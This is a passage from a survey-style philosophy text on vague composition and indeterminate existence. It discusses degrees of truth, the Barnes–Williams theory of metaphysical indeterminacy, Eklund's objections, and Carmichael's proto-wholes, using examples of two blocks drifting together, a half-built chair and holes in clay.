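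Smith seems to affirm what van Inwagen denies, that a thing can exist to a degree. However, they reach similar verdicts on whether there are such things. By the quantifier rule just given, "there is something that exists to degree 0.5" is true only to degree 0.5, because the one thing it describes exists only to that degree. Van Inwagen's verdict on "there is a borderline existent" is similar. But Smith's theory counts the half-existing fusion among the things it is about, whereas van Inwagen's borderline objects only stand in for simples. Van Inwagen also thinks it is nonsense to speak of things that exist only in other possible worlds, although he admits that such talk helps students follow the logic.

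Smith and van Inwagen also disagree about what a formal model can do. Smith intends his models to make clear sense of vague existence. Van Inwagen holds that a formal semantics only separates valid arguments from invalid ones, and that people come to understand indeterminacy through examples. He said this in reply to an article by Smith about identity, which van Inwagen, unlike Smith, thinks can be indeterminate. Smith had complained that van Inwagen's model used pairs of distinct objects to represent indeterminately identical objects.

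A similar complaint applies to the fuzzy domain. In the model, the half-existing fusion has the number 0.5 attached to it, but it is as definite an item as either block. Smith could answer that the item merely represents the fusion, which seems fair. If so, the model shows that people can reason consistently about half-existing things, but leaves open whether anything could half exist.

### The blocks at 0.5

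The most common objection to degrees of truth concerns what happens when sentences are combined. Under the usual rules, "not" takes one minus the value, "or" takes the maximum and "and" takes the minimum. Let "the blocks have a fusion" be true to degree 0.5. "They do not have a fusion" then gets 1 − 0.5, which is also 0.5. "They have a fusion or they do not" gets the maximum of 0.5 and 0.5, and "they have a fusion and they do not" gets the minimum, so both are 0.5. The rules give these results as the blocks approach each other:

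| They have a fusion | They do not | They do or they do not | They do and they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Critics think that every entry in the third column should be 1 and every entry in the fourth should be 0. Someone who can't say whether the blocks have a fusion can still be certain that they either do or don't, and that they don't do both. Kit Fine called such logical ties between unsettled claims "penumbral connections". Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, give another example, that nobody is both short and tall, which seems to hold even of people who are borderline cases of each. Theories based on precisifications keep these connections because, however things are made sharp, the blocks either have a fusion or don't.

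Changing the rule for "and" wouldn't solve the problem. "They have a fusion and they have a fusion" repeats a single claim, so it should get 0.5. According to the critics, "they have a fusion and they do not" should get 0. But both sentences use "and" to join two claims valued at 0.5, so no rule based only on those values can give them different results. The critics are therefore objecting to truth-functionality, the principle that the values of the parts fix the value of the whole sentence.

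Existence provides an especially awkward example. The sentence "The two blocks have a fusion, and there are exactly two concrete things" should not be true to any degree, since the fusion would be a third concrete thing. But each half of the sentence gets a degree of truth of 0.5, and so does the whole.

In an example from Parsons, rocks A, B and C are equally marginal parts of Mount Taranaki, with A and B close together and C on the other side. "If A is part of the mountain, so is B" seems truer than "if A is part of the mountain, so is C", and "if A is part of the mountain, so is A" seems completely true. Since all three rocks belong to the mountain to the same degree, a truth-functional rule for "if" must give the three sentences the same value.

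Defenders can reply that the critics mistake "p and not-p" for a contradiction. Pelletier points out that it is not one in three-valued logic. A real contradiction says that a sentence has two values at once, for example that "the blocks have a fusion" is both definitely true and definitely false, and this always gets the value 0. It is also always completely true that a sentence has one of the three values. Ordinary speech gives defenders some support as well. Nolan mentions van Inwagen's remark, made for another purpose, that "it is and it isn't" can be a proper answer to the question whether it is raining. People sometimes describe borderline cases this way, though they may only mean that it is raining in one sense and not in another.

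Nicholas Smith gives a more ambitious reply in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), deriving classical logic from degrees of truth by changing the definition of a valid argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are more than half true. "They have a fusion or they do not" is always at least half true, so it still counts as a law of logic. Because "They have a fusion and they do not" is never more than half true, it can't meet the standard for premises. Smith can therefore keep excluded middle as a law, which van Inwagen can't, but he has to accept that some laws are sometimes only half true.

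This seems a good reply to the worry that degree theories wreck ordinary reasoning. It also covers the sentence about a fusion in a world of exactly two things, because the values of its halves add up to 1 and the lower one can't exceed 0.5. It accounts less well for the feeling that such sentences are completely false, and it doesn't distinguish rock B from rock C. In *Undead argument*, Smith (2017) traces objections to how fuzzy theories treat compound sentences back to Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s, and maintains that philosophers have rebutted them several times. But for Parsons's rocks, the missing connection is between two unsettled claims, and giving each claim a single number doesn't record it.

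### Exact degrees and sharp lines

Many people accept indeterminate existence because they can't believe that composition begins at an exact point, but degrees of truth seem to bring exact points back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, a theory that avoids a sharp line between the true and the false gets one between the true and the intermediate, and any finite number of intermediate values only delays the problem. With van Inwagen's three values, there are two exact points instead of one, the first where "the blocks have a fusion" goes from 0 to ½ and the second where it goes from ½ to 1.

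Some believers in metaphysical indeterminacy may be happy with this. Pelletier suggests they could regard the third status as just as definite, in its own way, as truth and falsity, and attribute any doubt about where it begins to ignorance. Those who are not happy with this can add more truth values. Pelletier uses five to represent one level of higher-order indeterminacy, and thinks representing every level would require infinitely many.

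If there are infinitely many degrees of truth, "there is an F" can be completely true even though nothing is completely F. Suppose infinitely many candidates are F to degrees 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. None of these degrees reaches 1, but the sentence's degree of truth is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, which is 1. Likewise, if existence comes in degrees, it can be completely true that there is an F even though no F completely exists.

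The best reply to the charge of sharp lines is that not every sharp line is objectionable. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains Smith's view that a word such as "bald" is vague because, when two people have very similar hair, the claims that they are bald are very similar in truth. Suppose the blocks move from clear separation to clear contact in a thousand tiny steps. In the three-valued theory, at most two of those steps change the truth value, and they change it a lot. If truth comes in degrees, each step can raise the value by 0.001. Sider found it intolerably arbitrary that a minute shift should decide whether a thing exists, but here no minute shift makes much difference. There is still an exact point at which the value first rises above 0, but crossing it hardly matters.

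This reply seems to answer the objection about sudden jumps, and it is a reason to prefer a continuum of values to just three. But it doesn't explain why the fusion should exist to degree 0.5 at a given moment rather than 0.49. For vague language, Smith's 2008 book proposes "fuzzy plurivaluationism", the view that a vague statement need not have a unique meaning. Many assignments of degrees may then be acceptable, none uniquely correct. This is plausible for "Fred is bald", since our use of "bald" surely doesn't fix a value to two decimal places.

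Unsettled meaning can't as easily explain inexact degrees of existence if the indeterminacy is supposed to be in the world. If the degree of truth of "there are exactly three concrete things" is inexact because the sentence's meaning is unsettled, some of the indefiniteness comes from language, and Sider's argument that "there is" can't have several meanings becomes relevant again. Someone who wants to keep language out of it could say that the fusion exists to one exact degree that nobody can discover. But epistemicists say much the same about the moment at which the blocks begin to compose something, and a person who accepts undiscoverable degrees has less reason to find an exact, undiscoverable moment incredible.

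## Barnes and Williams: a world that is unsettled between complete alternatives

Smith's theory allows degrees between existing and not existing, but Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams allow none. They hold that the two blocks either have a fusion or have none, and that the world can be unsettled as to which. In *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy* (2009), they explain what this unsettledness is and give a logic for it. The logic is classical, so "the blocks have a fusion and they do not" is false at every stage as the blocks approach each other, whereas the usual fuzzy rules make it half true in the middle.

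### Nothing between having and lacking

Epistemicists and semantic theorists explain indefiniteness by something more basic, but Barnes and Williams don't think any worldly facts explain metaphysical indeterminacy. If the world is indeterminate in some respect, they treat that as a basic fact, much as some philosophers treat it as basic that the dinosaurs are in the past or that a coin could have landed the other way up. Ken Akiba does explain indeterminacy, by positing a "precisificational" dimension that Barnes and Williams do without. In Akiba's theory, reality extends along this dimension as well as through space and time, and a claim is indeterminate if it holds at one place along the dimension and fails at another.

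Barnes and Williams use the example of Fred, a foetus at an intermediate stage of development. They suppose it is indeterminate whether Fred has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, Fred either has the property of being a person or lacks it, and it is unsettled which. They reject the idea that he has a different property, sort-of-personhood, and the idea that he stands in some halfway relation to being a person.

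Barnes takes from the philosopher Crispin Wright a reason not to treat indeterminacy as an intermediate state. Such a state would be one more way for things to be, so if Fred were in it, his condition would be as settled as an adult's. An amber traffic light, for example, is in a definite third state and isn't unsettled between red and green. Jessica Wilson defends the opposite approach in *Are There Indeterminate States of Affairs?* (2014), where it can be a plain fact that something is in an indeterminate state.

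In *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, Eklund (2011) finds Barnes's thought compelling but doubts that it leads to classical logic. A philosopher could agree that there is no third state but say that neither of the two states obtains in Fred's case. Or the indeterminacy about whether Fred is a person could itself be a state that obtains alongside his being a person or his not being one, just as the possibility of rain can obtain alongside actual rain.

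Barnes and Williams largely concede the point. In *Response to Eklund*, they describe their reasons for using classical logic as mostly practical, because it is simple and well understood, and much successful science relies on it. They also wanted to show that classical logic alone provides no argument against metaphysical indeterminacy. They see no conflict between treating indeterminacy as basic and using a non-classical logic, so someone could combine their view of the nature of indeterminacy with van Inwagen's three truth values.

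### A working definition and a test

If indeterminacy is basic, nobody can explain it in simpler terms, and critics have complained that they don't understand what it is supposed to be. Barnes and Williams answer with a working definition: it is metaphysically indeterminate whether p if and only if (1) it is indefinite whether p, and (2) the source of the indefiniteness is the non-representational world, meaning the world apart from words, thoughts and other representations of it.

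Barnes and Williams intend this to help people grasp the term "indeterminacy", not to say what indeterminacy consists in. It relies on an ordinary notion of indefiniteness that people have before they have any theory of its source. With a little help, young children can sort cases into definite and indefinite without knowing theories such as supervaluationism. Barnes and Williams suggest that the indefinite cases belong together because of their role in people's thinking, such as the hedged answers they prompt. Different things could then fill this role in different cases, including unsettled word meanings and unsettledness in the world itself.

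"Source" is still a rather obscure word, but Barnes has proposed a test that makes it more concrete. If a sentence might still be indefinite, for some reason other than ignorance, even if we made all its representational content completely precise, then at least some of its indefiniteness comes from the world. "At least some" allows for mixed cases, in which a sentence contains a vague word and also concerns an unsettled matter.

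Williams's blue-green chair fails the test, because once "blue" has exact limits, the chair's exact shade settles whether it is blue. But if Sider is right, every word in "There are exactly three concrete things" is already precise, so none can be made more precise. Williams points out that if Sider has also ruled out the explanations from language and ignorance, anyone whose theory makes such sentences indefinite has a reason to locate the indefiniteness in the world.

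The test classifies cases but does not show that any case passes it. An epistemicist can accept the test and still hold that, once the words are precise, any remaining indefiniteness is ignorance.

### Eklund on metaphysical ambiguity

Eklund suspects that metaphysical indeterminacy is intelligible but doesn't think these explanations show that it is. He imagines a philosopher who believes in metaphysical ambiguity and argues that, since everyone understands ambiguity and what it is for something to have its source in the world, everyone understands ambiguity with its source in the world. On a counterpart of Barnes's test, a sentence is metaphysically ambiguous if it would remain ambiguous after somebody had given each of its words a single meaning. It is hard to see how any sentence could meet this definition, even though the definition is easy to follow.

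Ambiguity seems to come in only one kind, whereas indefiniteness already has a semantic kind and an epistemic kind. Eklund doubts that this difference helps. If there is a sharp boundary that nobody can find, one may well think there is no real indeterminacy, which leaves the semantic kind as the only uncontroversial one.

Barnes and Williams reply that people start with the general notion of indeterminacy and then propose theories about it, rather than forming the notion by collecting its kinds. If all indeterminacy turned out to come from language, that would be a discovery, whereas it is plausibly part of the meaning of "ambiguous" that ambiguity concerns language. They add that Barnes's test is meant only to pick out the right cases in terms that even a sceptic can accept. They agree that a definition of this sort would not make metaphysical ambiguity respectable. They suspect that if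 somebody managed to use "x is ambiguously F" for a feature of the world, it would just mean that x is indeterminately F.

The contrast with ambiguity seems right. People who wonder whether the future is open are not wondering about the word "future", and they can wonder without a theory of what openness would consist in. But Eklund readily allows examples like the open future.

Eklund is much more doubtful about vagueness, the phenomenon behind the sorites paradox. In *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2013), he favours a "hybrid view" on which the future or the quantum world may be indeterminate in itself, while vagueness always involves unsettled meaning. He observes that we can trace a sorites paradox to a particular word, such as "bald". By contrast, it may be indeterminate which of two slits an electron passed through without this being due to the electron or the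 slits.

This matters for composition because the half-built chair belongs to a sorites series, so on the hybrid view its indefiniteness should come from some word. Barnes and Williams reply that many philosophers, including Lewis, explain vagueness by first explaining borderline cases, and that for these philosophers, doubting worldly vagueness already means doubting worldly indeterminacy. Barnes and Williams can answer more directly by using the counting sentence. If that sentence contains no vague word, a defender of the hybrid view can't attribute its indefiniteness to one and must deny that composition is ever vague.

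### The candidate worlds

Barnes and Williams borrow the idea of possible worlds to reason about indeterminacy. A possible world in their sense is an abstract representation, something like a perfectly detailed description, that settles every question one way or the other. Philosophers who think of worlds this way usually hold that exactly one is "actualized", meaning that it represents reality just as it is.

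The model starts with all of these worlds and discards those that determinately misrepresent reality. With D for "determinately", a world w remains if and only if:

∀p (w represents that p → ¬D¬p)

In English, nothing true at w is determinately false. The worlds that meet this condition are the candidates for being actualized. If reality is completely determinate, there is only one candidate. If it is unsettled whether p, then p is true at one or more candidates and false at one or more others, and no candidate is determinately right or determinately wrong.

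It is then determinate that p if p is true at every candidate world, and indeterminate whether p if p is true at some and false at others. These rules resemble the supervaluationist's rules for "bald", except that the candidates here are possible ways for everything to be rather than possible meanings of a word.

Barnes and Williams offer the model as an aid to reasoning, since philosophers know a good deal about how to reason with possible worlds. They acknowledge that using its rules to define indeterminacy would be circular, because the model already uses "determinately" to select the candidates.

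Now suppose that the only unsettled matter is whether the two blocks have a fusion. There are two candidate worlds, alike except that the blocks have a fusion at one and not at the other:

| Sentence | World with a fusion | World without one | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocks have a fusion | true | false | indeterminate |
| There are exactly three concrete things | true | false | indeterminate |
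| There are exactly two concrete things | false | true | indeterminate |
| There are exactly two or exactly three | true | true | determinately true |
| The blocks have a fusion or they do not | true | true | determinately true |
| The blocks have a fusion and they do not | false | false | determinately false |
| The blocks have a fusion and there are exactly two concrete things | false | false | determinately false |

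Excluded middle holds because each candidate world is complete. In every candidate, the blocks either have a fusion or don't, but they have one in only some candidates. Likewise, it is determinate that there are two or three concrete things, but indeterminate which.

The sentence in the last row, which is a problem for degrees of truth, is false because its two halves are never true at the same world. The model also handles Parsons's rocks. Suppose that at every candidate world where rock A is part of Mount Taranaki, its neighbour B is too, but at some of those worlds rock C, on the far side, is not. Then "if A is part of the mountain, so is B" is determinately true, and "if A is part of the mountain, so is C" is indeterminate. Williams thinks the approach could probably be extended to provide degrees of determinacy.

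The example of the blocks requires one change to the formal model. Barnes and Williams give all worlds the same domain, which contains the objects that actually exist, but it is unsettled whether the blocks' fusion is one of those objects. The simplest remedy is to let each world have its own domain, as in Kripke's logic of possibility, and include the fusion in only one of them. Since the worlds are abstract representations, the blocks can have a fusion according to one of them without there being any such fusion, just as there can be a story about a murder that never happened. Unlike the fuzzy domain, the model therefore doesn't need a definite item to stand for a half-existing thing. Barnes and Williams left for later work the question of whether indeterminate existence is possible, and Barnes took it up in a 2013 reply to Sider.

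### Why every sentence is still true or false

Ordinary supervaluationists keep excluded middle but give up bivalence, because they equate truth with truth on every precisification. Williams had earlier proposed a version of the worldly theory with the same consequence. In their joint theory, Barnes and Williams keep bivalence by separating truth from determinate truth. A sentence is true if it is true at the actualized world. At each candidate world, it is true that that world alone is actualized, so it is determinate that exactly one world is actualized but indeterminate which. Whichever world it is, it is complete, so "the blocks have a fusion" is either true or false, though it is indeterminate which.

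The benefit appears in reasoning about determinacy itself. On the standard supervaluationist account, the sentence "the blocks have a fusion, but not determinately" can never be true, because it would have to be true on every precisification, and then the blocks would determinately have a fusion. In classical logic, proof by contradiction lets one infer the negation of any assumption that can't be true. But the negation of this sentence isn't true on every precisification either, so supervaluationists have to restrict proof by contradiction. In Barnes and Williams's theory, the sentence is true if the world with a fusion is actualized and false if the other one is, and proof by contradiction works as usual.

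Eklund suspects that the choice between the two accounts is partly verbal. Given the candidate worlds, we can introduce one word for being true at the actualized world and another for being true at all the candidates, and it may not matter which of these we call "truth". Barnes and Williams reply that valid arguments preserve truth, belief aims at it, and knowledge requires it, so there can be a real dispute about which notion fits these roles. Eklund's suggestion still has some force, since someone could accept everything Barnes and Williams believe about the blocks and disagree only about how to use "true".

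Eklund has another worry, more directly about the world. If it is indeterminate whether the blocks have a fusion, then either they have one and it is indeterminate whether they do, or they have none and it is indeterminate whether they do. Both alternatives sound odd. If the blocks do have a fusion, a candidate world without one seems to misrepresent them, and it is hard to see why it should remain a candidate. Eklund expects Barnes and Williams to reply that only a determinate fact can exclude a candidate. This follows from how they select candidates, but it will not remove the oddity for anyone who thinks a fact is enough to settle a question.

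An epistemicist can make the same point by borrowing the model and reading "determinate" as "knowable". The candidates are then the worlds that might be actual for all anyone could ever know. Timothy Williamson raised a difficulty of this kind for Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, who hold that our language has one correct interpretation but that nothing determines which. The difficulty is serious for them because they present their view as an explanation in terms of meaning. Barnes and Williams never promised an explanation, and they state that facts about determinacy don't depend on facts about knowledge. This is a fair defence, but the model is the same on both readings, so the difference between an unsettled world and an unknowable one lies entirely in the notion of determinacy, which they decline to explain.

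### What precise candidates leave out

Since every candidate world is precise, whatever holds at all precise worlds is determinately true. Suppose the blocks drift together over a thousand moments. At one candidate world their fusion first exists at the 400th moment, at another it first exists at the 401st, and so on up to the 600th. At each of these worlds there is a first moment at which the blocks have a fusion. It is therefore determinately true that there is an exact first moment, although no moment is determinately the first. (Whether the unsettled stretch has exact ends of its own depends on whether "determinately" can sensibly apply to claims about determinacy.)

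This is awkward for anyone who accepted indeterminate existence to avoid an exact starting point. Barnes and Williams can answer that it would be arbitrary for the 512th moment, rather than one of its neighbours, to be determinately the first, and that it is not. That answer will satisfy someone who objected that there is no reason for any particular moment to be the first, but not someone who thinks, as van Inwagen seems to, that there is no first moment.

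The same is true of spatial boundaries. At each candidate world every mountain has an exact boundary, even though Kilimanjaro seems to have a fuzzy one. Abasnezhad and Jenkins (2018), in *Metaphysical Vagueness Without Vague Objects*, argue that the theory gives a viable account of vagueness in the world but not of vague objects, and that it even gives grounds for rejecting them. This conclusion is tempting because if it is determinately true that Kilimanjaro has an exact boundary, the mountain itself hardly seems vague.

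One could reply that a vague object is just an object for which it is metaphysically indeterminate what parts it has or where it is. Williams finds this reading natural, and it does allow Kilimanjaro to be vague on the theory. But we have to be careful about which properties count. If it is unsettled whether the blocks have a fusion, it is also unsettled whether the reader of this sentence has the property of being such that the blocks have a fusion. Barnes and Williams discuss a similar case, in which a tiny indeterminacy about a distant particle seems to make everything else indeterminate too, and suggest considering only genuine properties such as electric charge.

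The objection matters more for the loosening table, which is a good candidate for a vague object, than for the blocks. Van Inwagen argued that no borderline object explains the indeterminacy about the blocks, and Barnes and Williams don't need one. Williams compares indeterminacy to contingency. When it is contingent that someone is sitting down, nobody feels obliged to say whether the contingency belongs to the person or to the property of sitting, and there seems no more reason to say what indeterminacy belongs to.

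Akiba has raised two further objections, based on arguments by Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon against indeterminate identity. Abasnezhad (2016), in *How (Not) To Argue Against Vague Object*, rejects both but thinks they help reveal the theory's limitations.

A more radical objection is that some indeterminate matters have no complete candidates at all. Darby, Pickup and Robson's *Deep Indeterminacy in Physics and Fiction* calls indeterminacy "deep" when it belongs to the nature of its subject, and illustrates this with fiction. Shakespeare never settles how many children Lady Macbeth has, but any reasonable number would fit the play. By contrast, Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* leaves open whether the governess sees ghosts or is losing her mind. Settling the question either way would misrepresent the story and make it a different and poorer one.

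Darby and his co-authors think quantum mechanics may be like James's story. On some interpretations, it is part of the theory that a particle with a definite position has an indeterminate momentum. A complete candidate world would have to give the particle both a definite position and a definite momentum. If the theory excludes that combination, every complete world determinately misrepresents reality, so no candidates remain. They propose to replace complete worlds with smaller possibilities that leave some questions unanswered.

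At a single moment, the blocks look more like Lady Macbeth's children, since a complete world at which they have a fusion seems possible, and so does one at which they don't. But if the nature of composition rules out an exact first moment at which the fusion exists, every complete history of the blocks contains something impossible, and the indeterminacy is deep. Believers in restricted composition can therefore use the model as it stands if they merely find it incredible that any particular moment should be the first. If they think an exact beginning is impossible, they need something like the smaller possibilities.

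### Whether simples ever compose anything

Barnes later applied the idea of an unsettled world to composition in a quite different way, in the 2014 article "Fundamental Indeterminacy". As Lee describes it in *From Indeterminacy in a Fundamental Theory to Fundamental Indeterminacy?*, the proposal starts from David Chalmers's observation that the debate between nihilists and universalists is in complete stalemate. Chalmers suspects that even the true theory of fundamental reality would not settle whether two cups have a fusion, and concludes that the question has no objective answer. Barnes suggests that someone with the same reasons could instead say that it is indeterminate whether simples compose a sum.

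If the world is unsettled between nihilism and universalism, moving the simples makes no difference. It is just as indeterminate whether two simples have a fusion when they are a mile apart as when they are side by side. By contrast, the half-built chair's existence is in doubt because its pieces are partly joined, and pushing them together or pulling them apart removes the doubt. The number of things also differs much more between nihilism and universalism than it does in the chair's case. In a world of ten simples, there are ten concrete things if nihilism is true and 1,023 if universalism is true, since universalists recognise one object for every selection of one or more simples.

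On this proposal, it can be indeterminate what exists even if composition is not restricted. If the only candidate worlds are ones where things always compose something and ones where simples never do, then restricted composition is false at all of them and so determinately false. Lewis could be right to reject restricted composition and still be wrong that it is never indefinite what exists. Eklund's hybrid view leaves room for this kind of indeterminacy because it involves no series of small steps, even if the view rules out indeterminacy about whether a half-built chair exists.

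Most philosophers think that whichever of nihilism and universalism is true is necessarily true, which seems to rule out a candidate world where the other holds. Barnes and Williams had already dealt with a problem of this form in mathematics. The standard axioms leave open the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Even if the hypothesis is indeterminate, it should not be true in some possible worlds and false in others. So they make all the possibilities precise together. On one way of doing this, the hypothesis is true in every possible world, and on another it is false in every possible world. Their logic therefore doesn't allow one to infer "determinately p" from "necessarily p". The same treatment works for nihilism and universalism.

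Lee accepts that such indeterminacy is intelligible but thinks there are better ways to respond to the stalemate. If a theory leaves open whether two cups have a fusion, the natural conclusion is that it is incomplete and so isn't the fundamental theory. If the theory is complete, Lee thinks the question was probably never substantive and only seemed so because of habits of language or thought. Barnes had cited structural realism, a view of quantum physics on which structure is basic, as a case where physicists and philosophers accept unsettled questions about the identity of particles without becoming anti-realists about them. Lee replies that James Ladyman, a leading structural realist, instead adopts a picture of reality in which questions about individual particles don't arise.

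Lee's reply weakens Barnes's example, though it doesn't show that every question a complete theory leaves open is empty. Barnes also argued in the 2014 article that if there is any metaphysical indeterminacy, some of it must be at the most fundamental level. Mariani (2020), in *Indeterminacy*, finds that the argument depends on two principles, one of them about what a complete description of reality must be like. If Barnes is right, the world can leave the half-built chair's existence unsettled only if something at the fundamental level is unsettled too. But a stalemate among philosophers is weak evidence of that, because they might be just as stuck if the world had settled the matter and they had no way of finding out.

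## Accounts that allow vague boundaries but no indeterminate existence

Some philosophers agree that it can be vague whether two blocks compose anything, but hold that there is always a definite number of things. If they are right, restricted composition does not require indeterminate existence, and the argument from vagueness fails at its second premise. The loosening table is an easy case for this view, but the half-built chair is harder. Kooiman (2023), in *Unraveling vagueness*, argues more generally that ordinary objects must be vague but that their vagueness need not make existence vague.

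### Carmichael's extra object

Carmichael holds that even in the hard cases, something definitely exists that the parts may or may not compose. In a nearly empty world, for example, some simples might hang together almost well enough to make a cloud, so that it is vague whether they compose anything. In Carmichael's view, this world definitely contains one thing besides the simples, a "proto-cloud". It is vague whether the simples are parts of the proto-cloud, and so whether they compose it.

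Carmichael's argument for proto-clouds starts from Lewis's theory that all vagueness comes from words with several precisifications. Suppose it is vague whether there is an F. Then either "there is" or "F" must have more than one precisification. Carmichael agrees with Sider that an unrestricted "there is" can't, so "F" must. "There is an F" is then true on one precisification of "F" and false on another, so something counts as an F on the first but not the second, which makes it a borderline F. Van Inwagen and Korman reject this inference, but Carmichael accepts it and concludes that whenever it is vague whether some things have a fusion, something is a borderline fusion of them.

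In the world of the two blocks, this means a third thing, which we can call a proto-whole, appears before they definitely join. It weighs as much as both blocks together and fills exactly the space they fill, so any gap between them is also a gap in it. This is because Carmichael holds that a thing inherits its mass and location from its borderline parts when none of them is definitely part of it. When the blocks join, the proto-whole becomes their definite fusion, much as a protostar becomes a star. Carmichael rejects the alternative, that a new object replaces it, because it would then be vague when the replacement happened and therefore vague when the new object began to exist.

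Van Inwagen had asked for something that is a borderline case of "is larger than either block". The proto-whole isn't one, since it is definitely larger than either block. Carmichael should therefore say that "there is something larger than either block" is true at the doubtful moment. Van Inwagen thought this impossible, because something would then definitely have both blocks as parts. But that doesn't follow if a thing can fill the space of both blocks without definitely having either as a part. It is still indeterminate whether there is something that the blocks compose, and the proto-whole is the borderline case of "is composed of the blocks" that the sensible theory requires. This seems a complete answer to van Inwagen for anyone who can believe in proto-wholes.

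Proto-wholes are odd, though, because it is vague whether they have smaller parts, and so whether they are simples, yet one would not expect a simple to fill two separate regions. Carmichael suggests using "simple" only for things that definitely have no smaller parts, which makes a proto-whole definitely not a simple. A critic could insist that anything spread over two regions must definitely have a part in each. Carmichael replies that this assumes what is in dispute, and that some philosophers already believe in extended simples, which fill a region without having a part in each portion of it.

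### An exact beginning

If the proto-whole is absent while the blocks are far apart and present at the doubtful moment, we can ask when it begins to exist. Carmichael answers that it begins at an exact point. Let A be "the blocks compose nothing" and let D mean "definitely". Carmichael borrows a further operator from Timothy Williamson:

D\*A ↔ DA ∧ DDA ∧ DDDA ∧ …

When D\*A holds, it is definite that the blocks compose nothing, definite that this is definite, and so on without end. Carmichael calls such cases "super-definite" and holds that a third thing exists in every other case.

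Super-definiteness is supposed to have a sharp boundary. If D\*A is true, each item in the list is definite, because the next item guarantees it. The whole list is therefore definite, which gives D\*A → DD\*A. This shows only that super-definite cases are definitely super-definite. Ruling out borderline cases on the other side of the boundary requires a further principle, such as that whatever is true is definitely not definitely false. Given that principle, the number of concrete things changes from two to three at an exact moment, perhaps the 351st of a thousand.

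Carmichael defends the line in two ways. First, anyone who explains vagueness by precisifications already has to accept it, so Lewis can't object. A man without a single hair is surely bald however many times one adds "definitely", which counts against avoiding the line by saying that almost nothing is super-definite. Second, people have no intuitions about where this line falls. They find it incredible that red should stop at an exact shade, but they have no opinion about where "definitely definitely definitely definitely red" stops.

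This is a good defence of a sharp line in the use of a word, but a less convincing defence of a sharp line at which an object comes into being. Korman points out that if "bald" happens to mean having at most 100,000 hairs instead of at most 99,999, the arbitrariness is only in the language. If a tiny shift of a block produces a third object, the world itself is arbitrary in the way Sider complained about.

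It is also unclear why the two lines should coincide. Suppose that "compose" is vague because of how people use it. If they had used it slightly more strictly, the last super-definite case of non-composition would have come slightly later. But a change in English surely wouldn't change when an object begins to exist in a world that contains only blocks. It therefore seems to be luck that the outermost limit of our word falls at exactly that moment. Carmichael could avoid this problem by placing the vagueness of composition in the world. But philosophers who already accept vagueness in the world have less need of proto-wholes, which Carmichael introduced to suit a theory of vague words.

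### Present, concrete or composite

Carmichael's proposal is a version of what Kovacs (2022), in *Against the status response to the argument from Vagueness*, calls the "status response". In each version, something definitely exists, and it is vague only whether it has the status of a present, concrete, composite object. The versions differ over which part of that status is vague.

One version relies on eternalism, the view that past and future things exist as well as present ones. When a hammer's head and handle are half joined, a future hammer exists, and it is vague whether they compose it yet. But as Korman notes, the worker might stop halfway. Then there is no past, present or future hammer, so the head and handle definitely compose nothing. Two half-joined pairs could therefore be exactly alike, yet composition would be vague in only one of them, merely because only that worker went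 on to finish the job. Korman compares this to saying that whether something is borderline red today depends on whether it will be red tomorrow. Lynne Rudder Baker accepts that whether composition is vague can depend on what happens later.

Another version uses the Barcan formula, a principle in the logic of possibility which says that if there could have been an F, then there is something that could have been an F. Suppose that a man with no sister could have had one. The formula then implies that there is something that could have been his sister. No actual woman qualifies if people could not have had different parents, so some defenders say that this thing has no location and is not a woman, but could have been one. Likewise, there is always something that the blocks could compose. It has no location while they are far apart and has one once they join, and in between it is vague whether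 it has one. Castillo-Gamboa attributes a general view of this kind to Williamson and sets it aside, along with Carmichael's, to argue against indeterminate existence.

This version directly answers Sider's counting argument. Sider's predicate *C* must exclude merely possible things, just as it excludes numbers and sets. If it can be vague whether something is one of these, then *C* is vague. "There are exactly three concrete things" is therefore indefinite because it contains an ordinary vague predicate, and "there is" can remain precise.

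The remaining versions make it vague only whether the thing is composite. Korman reports that Raul Saucedo, in an unpublished manuscript, agrees with Carmichael that something definitely fills the space of the head and handle, but holds that this thing is there even before assembly begins. Other philosophers identify material objects with the regions of space they occupy. The region made up of the two blocks' regions exists in any case, so these philosophers can say, without adding a new object, that it is vague whether the blocks compose that region.

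The last idea requires the fewest commitments, but it conflicts with a principle Carmichael finds plausible, that any regions compose a larger region. If the blocks are regions, they would then definitely compose the larger one, and there would be no vagueness. Defenders of the idea must either restrict composition for regions too or deny that every subregion is a part.

The main versions give different counts as the blocks drift together, leaving aside numbers, sets and all other merely possible things:

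| View | Far apart | Doubtful moment | Firmly joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate existence | 2 | indeterminate whether 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Carmichael | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Future fusion, if the blocks do join | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Possible fusion | 3, of which 2 are concrete | 3, but vague whether 2 or 3 are concrete | 3, all concrete |
| Saucedo | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only Carmichael has to say that the number of objects jumps at an exact point. The other versions avoid the jump because the third thing is there from the start. But if Saucedo's view applies to all separated things, there is an object exactly where someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower are. Universalists disagree only in saying that the nose and the tower compose that object, so the view stays only slightly closer to common sense than universalism does.

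### Holes, shadows and symphonies

Kovacs objects that the number of other things can also be indeterminate, including events, states of affairs, holes, shadows, created abstract things and tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple. According to Kovacs, the status response can't handle these cases if we understand such things in the right way. A reply that works only for material objects looks ad hoc when the same problem arises for so many other things.

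Holes illustrate the difficulty. As someone slowly presses a thumb into a lump of clay, at some stage it is unclear whether the clay has a hollow in it or only a slight unevenness. If a hollow is not a material thing, it isn't made of bits of clay, so it doesn't help to say that it is vague whether some bits compose it. It also doesn't help to call the hollow borderline concrete if hollows are never concrete in the relevant sense. The version that appeals to future objects would require the person to keep pressing. Shadows raise the same problem when a lamp gradually brightens behind a chair.

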